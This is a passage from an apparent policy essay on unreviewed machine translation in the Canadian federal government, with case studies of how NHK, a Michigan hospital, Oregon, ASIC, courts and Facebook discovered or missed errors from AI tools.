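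In its presentation, the Bureau warns users with the example of "bin", which a translator turned into "poubelle", a rubbish bin. Reevely and Hemmadi found the same mistake in a Bureau document from December 2024, on a sign that seemed to come from a security checkpoint and told French speakers to throw their keys, coins and phones in the garbage. Another sign told cyclists to ride "un seul fichier", which means a single document file. Both examples are older than GCtranslate, so they are not evidence of its accuracy. They are also easier for a French speaker to notice than a wrong date in a plausible sentence.

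In Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union that represents the translators, gives a more worrying hypothetical example, in which a French speaker misses out on a tax credit because an AI translation explained the rules badly. Under the notice, a professional should review any such page before it goes online.

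It is unclear whether departments follow the notice. Vachon (2026), in *Fédéral*, reports the union's complaint that AI translations increasingly go out without review. Hersberger said that departments use the tool as an excuse to accept lower quality, and often expect hundreds of thousands of translated words within days. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, so its complaint is weak evidence of how often this happens. But its members would notice if texts stopped arriving for review. The Secretariat could settle the question by comparing a sample of published pages with the Bureau's records of what it reviewed.

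The number of people who could do the reviewing is due to fall. According to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), the Bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 would cut 339 jobs as people retire or resign, about a quarter of its 2025 workforce of roughly 1,300. The cuts include administrators and managers as well as translators. A government spokesperson said the final number could vary and the Bureau would adjust its plans if demand for translation rose.

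Demand is a poor measure of how many translators are needed, because a department that wrongly believes its AI translations are fine will not ask for a translator. The Bureau would then see less demand and keep fewer translators, leaving fewer people to check the tool later. If a tenth of the words GCtranslate had translated by June 2026 needed a professional's review, that would be 38 million words, or 15% of the professionals' annual output. The Bureau would need to plan for that work before the translators left.

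Kelly Burke, Canada's official languages commissioner, told The Canadian Press that a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors. Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, told Capital Current that an impressive number of pages does not guarantee effective communication. She hoped for careful evaluation and monitoring, especially in the early stages.

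### Who notices when a tool should stop?

Organisations have stopped using AI tools for very different reasons. NHK, the Japanese broadcaster, ended its AI subtitles the same day an employee noticed that the Chinese version used China's name for disputed islands. The system relied on Google Translate, according to a professional interpreter's blog (rpstranslations, 2026, *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*). NHK could react so quickly because someone on its staff saw the subtitles, understood them and knew why the name mattered. In the office, by contrast, nobody could have understood them. The trigger was also political. A mistranslated flood warning might have done viewers more harm without causing such embarrassment.

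In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had led to spurious alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). The hospital did not wait to learn how many of the tool's outputs were wrong. A study of 24 American hospitals found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Staff could see that the tool was behaving strangely before anyone had confirmed which patients had sepsis. A machine translator gives no such signal, because it produces one translated letter for each letter it receives, however bad the Spanish is.

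Oregon's child-welfare agency dropped a screening algorithm because of evidence about the Allegheny County tool that had inspired it. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research from Carnegie Mellon University, which found that the Allegheny algorithm would have flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. Within weeks, Oregon told its staff that it would stop using its own tool by the end of June. Oregon's screeners could hardly have spotted the problem from individual scores, because the disparity shows up only across many cases. The decision depended instead on outsiders having studied a similar tool and a news agency having reported the result.

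Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, ran its own test before putting an AI tool to work. In early 2024, it had an AI model and its staff summarise the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. The human summaries received 81% of the available points and the AI summaries 47%. The assessors thought the AI summaries could create more work, because people would have to go back to the originals. ASIC did not use the model in its regulatory work. The model, Llama 2, is long obsolete, and a current one would do far better. ASIC's method would still work, because people who knew the sources judged the output blind while it was still easy to stop.

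Canada's Supreme Court also tested a translation tool before relying on it. The registrar's office had software translate several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies, according to National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*. A court that works in both languages has lawyers and translators who can compare the two versions, so it can find problems at the first stage that the clerk's office might not discover for years.

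When nobody is assigned to check a system's output, a mistake may be discovered only after it has harmed someone. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to rpstranslations, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest, though any Arabic speaker could have checked it in seconds. Facebook apologised.

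American courts have also examined translations that police relied on at the roadside. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English for permission to search his car. The Spanish question could mean "Can I find the car?", which is how Google Translate rendered it when translating it back into English. The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. Professional interpreters later examined the conversation, and a federal court excluded the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented.

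Backtranslation revealed the problem in this case, and the trooper could have seen it at the time by translating the Spanish back into English. But nobody checked until there was a criminal case and a defendant with a strong reason to challenge the translation. Someone who gets a wrong letter about a small benefit is unlikely to have a lawyer or an interpreter.

Pennsylvania's courts excluded evidence from a similar search in 2018, after a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone with a translation app back and forth. The app left some of the driver's longer answers untranslated and turned one into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper carried on, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his car.
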